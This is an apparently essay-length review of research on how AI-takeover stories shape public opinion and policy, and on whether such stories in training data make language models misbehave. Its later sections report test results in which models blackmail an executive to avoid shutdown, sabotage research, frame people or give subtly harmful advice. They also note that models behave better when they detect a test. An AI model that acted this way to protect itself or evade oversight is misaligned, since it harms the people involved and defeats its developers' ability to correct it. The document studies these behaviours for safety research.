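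Students who were told that a story was fiction became about as absorbed in it as students who thought it was true, and their beliefs ended up about as close to the story's. Many students in the early experiments forgot which label they had seen, so students in the last one had to confirm it before reading, and the result was the same. A writer's disclaimer may therefore have little effect. Clymer introduces his story about U3 as a future he fears and doesn't expect, but a reader who is gripped by it may not keep that distinction in mind. However, neither story in the experiments was about AI. People already know that stabbings happen, and they may more strongly resist a story about machines conquering the world.

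### How much stories persuade

The effect extends beyond students and icebergs. *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025) combined 77 experimental comparisons that used films, television and radio dramas and involved 24,380 people. Audiences' beliefs moved towards the story's message by about 0.3 standard deviations, compared with people who saw nothing or something irrelevant. That is enough to move a person from the exact middle of the comparison group to about the 62nd percentile. The effect was about as large when researchers measured it after a delay, but smaller in ordinary settings than in laboratories and online. Most of the dramas dealt with health or with prejudice against groups such as migrants, so the figure is only a rough guide to films about AI.

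A plain factual message may work almost as well as a story. In the 14 comparisons between a story and a factual message with the same content, the story's advantage was too small to distinguish from chance. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that they attract large and varied audiences. That would apply to takeover fiction, since *The Terminator* has drawn a far larger audience than a lecture on instrumental convergence would.

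Absorption also reduces objections less than one might expect from the theory. Ratcliff and Sun (2020), in *Overcoming resistance through narratives*, pooled nine experiments and found that stories met with slightly less resistance than other messages, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Across 25 studies, the correlation between engagement and resistance was −0.131, so differences in engagement accounted for less than 2% of the variance in resistance. The same story can also affect people differently. *Evidence of Heterogeneity in the Direction and Magnitude of Narrative Effects* reports different patterns of absorption and counter-argument in three separate samples.

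### Victims, fear and hope

In one experiment, 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia read a short account of a danger from AI, such as biased facial recognition, deepfakes, harmful chatbots or the design of chemical weapons. One version of each account described what happened to a single victim, and the other gave statistics about the size of the problem. All the accounts made readers more concerned, but those about a victim did so significantly more, apparently because readers found them more vivid.

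The most compelling account in the experiment concerned a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed. It was also the only one set in an imagined future, while the others drew on news reports. A takeover would threaten billions of people who have not been harmed yet, and it is usually hard to make anyone feel that kind of threat. Writers address this by inventing a few of those people, as Cameron did with Sarah Connor. But the experiment didn't include a takeover, and its volunteers came from an online research panel, so the result may not carry over to officials or to stranger plots.

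Making people more worried about AI is also different from winning their support for a policy. Another experiment showed 1,200 Americans messages about the risk that AI could cause human extinction. A fearful tone raised their estimate of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause in AI development. A hopeful tone raised support for regulation most, partly because it made people think regulation could work. The messages weren't stories, but the difference matters for a writer choosing an ending, because an audience that leaves the cinema terrified may be less likely to support regulation, such as a licensing scheme, than one that has seen people succeed.

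In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues argue that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how quickly exponential growth happens, and can't connect the danger to their own lives. The paper, which included a test of messages on 1,063 people, recommends talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. It studied campaign messages, though, and a good novelist might supply the personal connection that a slogan lacks.

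### Killer robots and other films

Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter studied whether films affect what Americans think about autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person's decision. Campaigners for a ban call them "killer robots", and supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of drawing on fears from Hollywood films. According to their article on the politics site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and series, several of them featuring such robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before giving their opinion of the weapons, so that the films would be fresh in their minds, and half answered it afterwards.

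Thinking about the films first had no significant effect on opposition to autonomous weapons in the sample as a whole, and neither did the phrase "killer robots". People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and being reminded of the films strengthened their opposition. Young and Carpenter conclude that people mostly fear the weapons themselves. In an earlier survey, Carpenter found that the campaign's name made no difference to support for a ban.

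The experiment tested the effect of reminding people of films, but it couldn't test the effect of a lifetime of watching them, because researchers can't randomly assign Americans to grow up without *The Terminator*. If almost everyone already knows what a killer robot is, a reminder may add little because the films have already influenced their views. Heavy viewers also differ from other people in many ways, so their opposition may have come from whatever drew them to science fiction.

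Fewer experiments show people actual fiction. The psychologist Markus Appel and his co-authors had some people watch a full-length film with a humanoid robot in a main role and others watch a different film. Afterwards, those who had seen the robot film had a clearer idea of what humanoid robots were. *It's the End of the World and They Know It* (2018) reports three experiments with dystopian fiction, which made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no sign that the stories reduced people's trust in politics or their belief that they could influence it.

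A frightening idea about AI can affect readers even without a plot. In *Exposure to the Concept of AI-Only Social Media*, 170 Americans read one of two short articles, one about websites where AI agents talk to one another without people and the other about ordinary uses of AI. The first article made readers see AI as more of a threat to humanity, mainly among heavy users of AI tools.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the largest of these studies, with 10,800 participants in three experiments. Participants saw news headlines that described AI as a possible catastrophe, a source of present harm or a benefit. The catastrophe headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation, which concerned them much more throughout.

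### An evening at Harvard

Soares has measured the effect of making the case in person. In March 2026 he spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the story of Sable. He talked for about 13 minutes, answered objections from Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, for about 35 more, and then took audience questions. Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys with answers that could be matched.

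The main question was how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies continue largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges. The average answer, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look larger. Of the 89 people, 54 didn't change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

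| How much they already knew | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The survey tested a talk on a self-selected audience and had no control group. Some people might have changed their answers because they were asked twice, and others might have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The audience was also far from typical, since it began at a probability of around 50%, while the median AI researcher who answered a similar question in a 2023 survey gave 5%. Soares was measuring the effect of his own talk, though he and Kestin discuss the unusual audience and the pressure to agree.

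People who knew little about the subject changed their views most. Shepherd would expect this, since she values films for introducing people to the idea, but newcomers may also have had fewer objections ready. The responses of the ten self-described experts can't show whether that was the case, because only two of them changed their views at all.

### Nobody has tested the twist

The table sorts the studies of AI and of fiction by what they showed people.

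| Study | What people saw or heard | Was it fiction? | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victims and statistics | Short accounts | One imagined case, the rest from news reports | Particular harms from AI |
| Fear and hope | Messages | No | Extinction and catastrophe |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Messages | No | Extinction and everyday harms |
| Young and Carpenter | Questions about films they had seen | Only as a reminder | Autonomous weapons |
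| Appel | A full-length film | Yes | A humanoid robot |
| *It's the End of the World and They Know It* | Dystopian stories | Yes | Dystopia in general |
| AI-only social media | An article | No | AI agents talking to one another |
| Hoes and Gilardi | News headlines | No | Catastrophe, present harms and benefits |
| Kestin and Soares | A talk and discussion | No | Extinction or loss of control |

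None of these studies compared people given a story about AI taking over the world with people who hadn't read one, and none tested the twist that the machine has already won. Claims about how that twist affects readers are therefore guesses based on the effects of other stories.

Researchers could easily test how takeover stories change readers' beliefs by writing three versions of one story: one that reveals the machine's victory at the start, one that reveals it at the end, and one in which people keep control. They could then ask readers how likely a real takeover is, whether they would support closer inspection of AI systems, and whether a year without any sign of trouble would reassure them. If a late reveal teaches people to distrust periods of calm, readers of that version should find such a year less reassuring than the other readers do.

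Tobin's work on the curse of knowledge gives a reason to expect that stories in which the machine has already won will make a takeover seem more obvious in hindsight. They could also leave readers feeling helpless. The experiments with dystopian fiction are somewhat reassuring, since those stories didn't weaken people's belief that they could influence politics. But popular dystopias usually include a rebellion for the audience to cheer, while Asimov gives Byerley nothing to rebel against.

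### *WarGames* and the President's question

A film can change policy without changing public opinion if someone with power over that policy sees it. The usual example is John Badham's *WarGames* (1983), in which a teenager looking for computer games breaks into an American military computer and starts a simulated nuclear war. The computer can't tell the game from reality and tries to launch the country's missiles.

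Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, according to TWZ's *War Games, the Film That Inspired Reagan to Take Cybersecurity Seriously*, which links to the Reagan Library's list of films he and his wife saw. The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016) tells what happened next. At a White House meeting a few days later, Reagan described the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was much worse than Reagan thought. Officials wrote memos and studies for 15 months, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, a classified directive on the security of government computers and communications.

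The screening and the directive are on record, but the conversation that connects them comes from Kaplan's book, published more than thirty years later. New America's *How Sci-Fi Like 'WarGames' Led to Real Policy During the Reagan Administration* calls the film one of the best examples of science fiction directly influencing policy. It takes the conversation from Kaplan, as TWZ does, so neither article is independent evidence that the conversation happened. Kaplan's account is still plausible, since he is a reporter who specialises in military history and the order of events fits what he describes.

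If Kaplan is right, Reagan used the film about as well as anyone could. He asked whether hackers could start a war, rather than treating the film as evidence that they could, and people with access to the real computers went to find out. Specialists already understood the weakness, but the film prompted a president to ask about it. The directive tried to keep intruders out of computers but didn't address the other half of the plot, whether a computer should have control of missiles.

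Reagan left better evidence of his reaction to another film that year, *The Day After*, which shows the aftermath of a nuclear war. He wrote in his diary that it was very effective and left him "greatly depressed". But he had worried about nuclear war since at least his 1980 campaign, and the diary can't show whether the film led to his 1987 treaty with the Soviet Union on nuclear missiles, as its admirers sometimes claim.

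### Biden's film and Vance's reading

Bruce Reed, Joe Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press in 2023 that the President had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. The film's villain, a rogue AI called the Entity, sinks a submarine in the opening minutes. Reed said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, the film would have given him plenty more to worry about. On 30 October 2023, Biden signed an executive order that, among other things, required companies building the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government.

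The film probably didn't cause the order, though people often retell the story that way. Reed didn't say it did, and the film opened in July 2023, the same month the White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies and said it was already preparing an executive order. Reed also mentioned other things that had impressed Biden, including fake images of himself and software that imitated people's voices. Seeing the film may have added some urgency, but work on the policy had begun before the film reached cinemas.

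In May 2025, Vice President JD Vance told Ross Douthat that he had read *AI 2027*. Douthat asked whether the American government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause too.

That answer is very close to the reasoning of the scenario's officials when they decide to keep Agent-4 running, a decision that ends in disaster. Vance may have taken the scenario as a warning about losing the race, or he may have thought this way before he read it. His remarks show that he read it and took the subject seriously, but he didn't connect it to any government decision.

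A one-sentence statement about AI risk has left clearer evidence of its influence on officials than any of these stories. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) note in their review *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, repeated its warning almost word for word in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Anyone can check this by comparing the two texts, whereas historians tracing a film's influence on an official have to rely on the account of someone who was there.

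### Who benefits from the fear

Some critics think takeover stories help the companies that the stories appear to accuse. Ed Finn, who runs Arizona State University's Center for Science and the Imagination, put the case in October 2026. AI's promoters say that the technology is incredibly dangerous, and also that they must be the ones to build it, as fast as possible. They say nobody can govern it, so the industry has to regulate itself. The next step is to raise money, and Finn sums this up as "The singularity is near, but the IPO is nearer." (An IPO is a company's first sale of shares to the public.)

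One complaint is that frightening stories about AI serve as advertising for it, since a machine that could conquer the world could presumably also do routine work such as accounting. Executives borrow from fiction to describe their products. Finn mentions that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, alluded to *Her*, a 2013 film about a man who falls in love with an AI, when introducing a version of ChatGPT.

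This explains why a company might repeat takeover stories even if they were false, and is a good reason to give little weight to a company's own warnings. If a firm would call its product dangerously powerful whether or not it was, the claim is almost no evidence either way. But for the same reason, the firm's motive isn't evidence that the danger is imaginary. Many of the people who tell these stories also want things that would cost the industry a great deal. Yudkowsky and Soares, for example, aren't promoting a product when they present Sable as a reason to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

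The evidence from politics is also mixed. Bareis and colleagues describe SB 1047, a Californian bill, as a product of the fear of catastrophic AI. The bill would have required safety tests and made companies liable for certain harms, but the state's governor vetoed it in 2024. They cite it because critics say it drew attention towards speculative threats. But it also counts against the view that such fears simply serve the industry, since it would have put new duties on AI companies.

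The second complaint is that takeover stories can make AI's rise look inevitable and hide the human choices behind it. Drawing on Jill Lepore's book about the "artificial state", Finn argues that the present wave of AI seems unstoppable but results from human choices and depends on many people continuing to believe in it. In *Terminator 3*, the robot tells John Connor that the war is inevitable and that his earlier victory only postponed it. The already-won twist is especially open to this criticism because it leaves its characters nothing to decide.

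This criticism applies much less to other takeover stories. *AI 2027* stops the plot at a committee vote and shows what follows from each result, and Shepherd's writers end up setting their series at a time when people can still prevent the disaster. Butler's 1863 letter ends with a call to destroy the machines. All of these authors agree with Finn that people are choosing this future, but they are more afraid of it.

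### Does the apocalypse crowd out everything else?

A related charge is that talk of catastrophe distracts people from harm that AI is already doing. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* told people to stop talking about AI doomsday, arguing that "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive." Some of the specialists interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* had a similar worry about stories. One, a humanities scholar, said that the wonderful stories in books such as Bostrom's and Tegmark's make their subject very easy to talk about, but that this doesn't mean the greatest risk lies there.

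*Big bang, low bar* answers the editorial. Its title suggests the argument that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves discussion. That is a sound principle for deciding what to examine, but it doesn't settle how much time to spend on it, and people who call the discussion a distraction mostly object to the time spent.

Hoes and Gilardi directly tested the charge that talk of AI catastrophe distracts people from present harms. People who read about catastrophe didn't worry less about those harms, and this result is the best evidence against the charge. In a University of Zurich statement, Gilardi said that public discussion shouldn't be "either-or". *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* points out that Hoes called the catastrophic view "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result, so she was evidently not trying to please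 the people whose position it helped.

Hoes and Gilardi's experiments measured how worried members of the public said they were after reading headlines. People can become more worried about two things at once, but a parliamentary committee has a fixed number of meetings and a research funder has a fixed budget. The critics whom Bareis and colleagues cite are concerned with these resources. They could be right about a legislature even though Hoes and Gilardi are right about the public. Counting hearings, grants and column inches before and after a famous warning would help test this.

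Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI catastrophe and found many bold claims with little support, and few papers that considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. They want researchers to spend less time on the worst possible outcome and more on how AI becomes embedded in institutions. They searched for papers in September 2024, a few months before Kulveit and colleagues published their account of gradual disempowerment, which treats this embedding as a possible catastrophe in itself.

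## What happens when AI models are trained on takeover stories

Developers train language models on takeover stories and on the reviews, forum arguments and research papers that discuss them. In Gwern's story, a model called HQU reads about an imaginary AI that seizes power, and starts to act as if it were that AI. Researchers have begun testing whether real models show a less dramatic version of this effect.

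### How a model could learn a part

Developers build a chatbot in two main stages. In the first, *pretraining*, the model learns to predict very large amounts of text, one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. To predict stories well, it has to learn something about how different kinds of characters behave. A model trained on enough science fiction should predict that a computer will resist being switched off. In the second stage, developers train the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, mostly through sample conversations and rewards for good answers.

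Assistant training can't cover every situation. When the model meets one that resembles nothing in that training, it may fall back on what it learned in pretraining. An inbox full of secrets and a threat to shut down the AI look like the opening of a thriller, so the model may continue the story. It could do this just by predicting what an AI in that scene would do next, without any lasting wish to survive.

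### The blackmail test

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) used this idea to explain why Claude, their employer Anthropic's model, failed a test in which it handles email at an invented company. The model learns that an executive called Kyle is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. The blackmail rate is the share of runs in which the model threatens to expose the affair.

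The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) gives the blackmail rates from the original 2025 study as 96% for Claude Opus 4, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. These rates come from tests that gave each model a goal, a threat and the means to act on it, not from ordinary use. Anthropic says it has never seen the behaviour outside tests. But The Next Web points out that the explanation that the model was only playing a part would be little comfort to a real person in Kyle's position, who would receive the same email.

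Kutasov and colleagues considered three causes. The assistant training might have accidentally rewarded such behaviour, training in other skills might have had a bad side effect, or the safety training might have had a gap. They mainly blame the gap in safety training, because nearly all of that training for Claude 4 consisted of chat without tools such as an email account. When they gave experimental models further training with rewards, misbehaviour fell, which suggests the rewards weren't causing it. However, that training used exercises aimed at harmlessness, so the result is weaker evidence about the side effects of training in other skills, such as coding.

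### Changing the name and adding stories

In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 has an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in the scenario. The model misbehaved significantly more often when the AI had a different, randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude. This suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour to the character called Claude, and that the model associated AIs in general with worse behaviour. The rate of misbehaviour was still quite high under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the problem.

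The researchers then tried to change those general expectations. They took a model that had finished pretraining and trained it on 14 million tokens of new stories written by another model, roughly the length of a hundred novels. The stories were about AIs that follow Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and act. A comparison model skipped this step, and both models then received the same ordinary chat training. The model trained on the stories misbehaved significantly less often in a set of tempting scenarios, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail or similar temptations.

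Training on a larger collection of stories and other documents about the constitution, such as imitation blog posts and podcast transcripts, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The experiments mostly used versions of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the 65% can't be compared directly with the 96% for Claude Opus 4. The fall to 19% also doesn't measure the effect of fiction alone. In a separate comparison that isolates it better, adding about 12,000 stories to other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehaviour by a factor of between 1.3 and 3. Those stories described how a character sets boundaries or stays calm in a hard conversation. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether that emphasis matters or whether any stories about kind AIs would work.

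Training without stories also reduced misbehaviour. Three tests measured whether the AI would blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced the average rate of misbehaviour across these tests only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more of these examples it fell to about 1%. Conversations in which a *user* faces a dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice worked just as well, using 3 million tokens instead of about 85 million.

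### What the headlines claimed

Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations of AI from science fiction. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes the sentence in full, but its headline omits "most likely". The Next Web went further, saying in its headline that Claude had learned to blackmail by reading stories.

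Anthropic encouraged this reading in a post on X, which TechCrunch quoted. Slashdot's *Anthropic Says 'Evil' Portrayals of AI Were Responsible For Claude's Blackmail Attempts* reproduces part of the TechCrunch report. In the post, Anthropic says it believes the original source of the behavior was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and ...". The post states this more confidently than the technical account does and doesn't mention the gap in safety training. The quoted description also covers more than fiction, since essays warning about AI portray it this way too.

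Every experiment in *Teaching Claude Why* added material or changed the later training, and none removed science fiction from the training text. The experiments show that stories can improve behaviour in these tests, but adding good stories could help even if bad ones had never done any harm. It is reasonable to infer that older stories caused the blackmail, though the model could also have learned it from thrillers in which people use secrets to protect their jobs.

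A direct test would be to pretrain two otherwise identical models, one with takeover fiction in its data and one without, then give both the same assistant training. Pretraining a large model is expensive, which may explain why Anthropic didn't run this test.

### Removing AI from the training text

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, came closest to this test, using much smaller models. They studied *self-fulfilling misalignment*, the idea that training on text that depicts misaligned AIs makes models misaligned. They compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text.

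One model learned from ordinary web text. For the second, a filter removed documents about AI in general and those that mentioned intelligent machines such as HAL 9000 negatively. The filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining text. The other two models learned from unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the total. In these documents, AIs faced a serious temptation, which they gave in to in one model's set and resisted in the other's. The synthetic documents included imitation research papers, news articles, science fiction and film plots.

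The researchers then gave each model 4,174 short scenarios with two possible actions, one aligned and one misaligned. Another AI had written the scenarios from articles, interviews and a textbook about AI safety. In one, based on the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 works out how to make its successor loyal to itself, the model chooses whether to design its successor to follow the developers' goals or the model's own. The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions. For the last column, the researchers had given every model the same assistant training and told it to be helpful, honest and harmless.

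| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions | Article questions after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Misbehaving AIs added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

The result in the second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI makes models behave worse. It can't show that fiction is responsible, because the filter also removed news, research and ordinary discussion of AI. Nobody has yet reported an experiment that removed only the stories.

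The effect of adding bad examples is harder to interpret. Picking at random would give 50%, so a rise from 45% to 51% might mean that the model was choosing more randomly rather than becoming more inclined to misbehave. The rise also did not appear on the textbook questions. After assistant training, the model that had seen extra misbehaviour did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to correct in later training.

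Timing seems to matter, though. When the researchers added the bad examples only at the end of pretraining, the model chose the misaligned action on 73.5% of the article questions, well above chance. After assistant training it still did so on 43%, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. In these tests, then, text about misbehaving AIs can sometimes make a model more likely to choose misaligned actions even after assistant training.

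The good examples had a much larger and more consistent effect. However, choosing between two written options is very different from handling a company's email, and the models were too small for more realistic tests. Pretraining was also too expensive for Tice and colleagues to repeat each run and see how much the results varied by chance.

### Weaker effects in larger models

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tested the effect of the same documents by comparing three versions of a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Two went through *midtraining*, an extra stage between pretraining and the later training, on 340 million tokens of documents about either well-behaved or misbehaving AIs. The third skipped it. All three then learned to reason through math and coding problems, without any safety training that might have hidden the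 effect of the documents.

The original result partly held up. On the original multiple-choice questions, the three versions ranked as expected, but with smaller gaps. On more realistic tests of the behaviour developers care about most, including tests for deliberate cheating on impossible programming tasks, the three had about the same average score.

OpenAI also ran a version of the blackmail test. The model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs did best, which agrees with Anthropic's result. But the model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs also did better than the one with no extra documents. If depictions of bad AIs were enough to cause blackmail, this second model should have done worse. OpenAI suggests that both sets of documents may have made the models more sensitive to alignment issues. They may also have made the models better at recognising tests, and models tend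 to behave better when they detect one.

The two companies' results don't directly contradict each other. They used different documents, and Anthropic followed them with training aimed at harmlessness, while OpenAI followed them with reasoning exercises. A good starting point may fade unless later training supports it.

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to alignment midtraining when later training works against it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading voyages, and wrote 190 million tokens of midtraining documents about AIs that follow a charter of fair rules. They then trained the model on 8,192 assignments in which the fairest crew was also the cheapest, so the answers didn't show which consideration mattered. When fairness and cost later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.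 When the researchers replaced 164 of the 8,192 training examples (2%) with ones that favoured the cheaper crew over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

Both versions still spoke well of the charter when asked, so an interview wouldn't have revealed the change. The models also learned rules poorly from the documents if the practice examples never demonstrated them. For two such rules, the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in the largest model and from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. Baines and colleagues studied mainly one artificial task and usually ran each condition only once. They also relied on published methods, and AI companies may have better ones. Still, their result suggests that good stories may not protect a model from careless training afterwards.

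The result is also somewhat reassuring about bad stories. A second model, trained on documents about AIs that maximise profit, chose the cheaper crew 92% of the time. Replacing 2% of its practice examples with ones that favoured the charter reduced this to 46%. If a few examples can counteract a large quantity of text, they might also counteract some of what a model learned from stories about Skynet. However, Skynet appears throughout pretraining data, in many kinds of text, so its influence may be harder to undo than that of an invented charter.

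### Stories without any machines

Filtering out stories about robot villains would leave in stories about people, which can also change an assistant's behaviour. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes experiments in which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was further trained on 6,000 short stories about one person advising another. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with advice that sounds friendly but is subtly harmful. The trained model gave this kind of advice in 16% of test conversations with rude users, and never to polite users. When the training set included none of those 100 stories, the rate for rude users was 0.9%.

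Characters who resembled the assistant had more influence on the model. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, while dismissive characters talked about crows. After training on both, the model was more likely to adopt the habit of talking about bees.

This may matter for takeover stories. AM, the torturer in Ellison's story, is nothing like a chatbot, whereas Agent-5 in *AI 2027* is polite and useful until it no longer needs people. If the same pattern holds in pretraining, a plot built on the treacherous turn could be a worse influence than one about an openly hateful machine, even though it gives human readers a better idea of the danger. But *Story Imprinting* trained models on its stories after pretraining, with no other text mixed in, whereas a real takeover story is a tiny part of the pretraining data.

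### Filter, add or leave writers alone

The fall from 45% to 31% among the small models is evidence for filtering, but the filter removes useful knowledge along with bad examples. A model that had never seen a discussion of misalignment would be a poor assistant to researchers working on the problem or officials who wanted advice about it. The filtered model also scored worse than the ordinary one on a questionnaire about manipulative and callous traits. Tice and colleagues think it had learned too little about how an AI should behave, so its answers were closer to random.

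The researchers prefer adding good examples to the training text over filtering out bad ones. With the good examples included, filtering reduced the rate of misaligned choices, measured after assistant training, only from 9% to 7%. They still see a case for removing some especially harmful material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, which could help a model work out when someone is watching.

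The Next Web doubts that adding stories can work in the long run, because the internet produces stories about evil AI faster than Anthropic can write stories about good ones. The experiments with small models suggest that Anthropic may not have to keep up. Adding good examples, which made up about 1% of the text, had a larger effect than removing the 9% that the filter flagged.

It is less clear that the additions should be fiction. Tice and colleagues also tried adding public-domain novels rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. The novels did far worse than the team's documents about AIs facing serious temptations. Much of a novel describes scenery and other characters, and a small model may not generalize from a pleasant raft journey to whether an AI should resist being shut down. The successful documents also closely resembled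 the test questions, which may have given them an unfair advantage. Anthropic's stories worked without resembling the test questions, but the models were larger and trained differently.

The remaining option is to leave writers alone and fix the later training. Asking writers for friendlier robots would achieve little, since *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* would still be in the training text. A 100,000-word novel is about 130,000 tokens, or roughly one part in four million of the text that even these small models were trained on. Developers control all of the later training. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour faster by adding descriptions of tools to existing safety exercises and making the background instructions more varied and complex, although the model never needed to use the tools.

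Anthropic now combines better training with better stories. Kutasov and colleagues expect that a model rewarded for cheating in training exercises may still learn to cheat, even if it has read many stories about admirable AIs.
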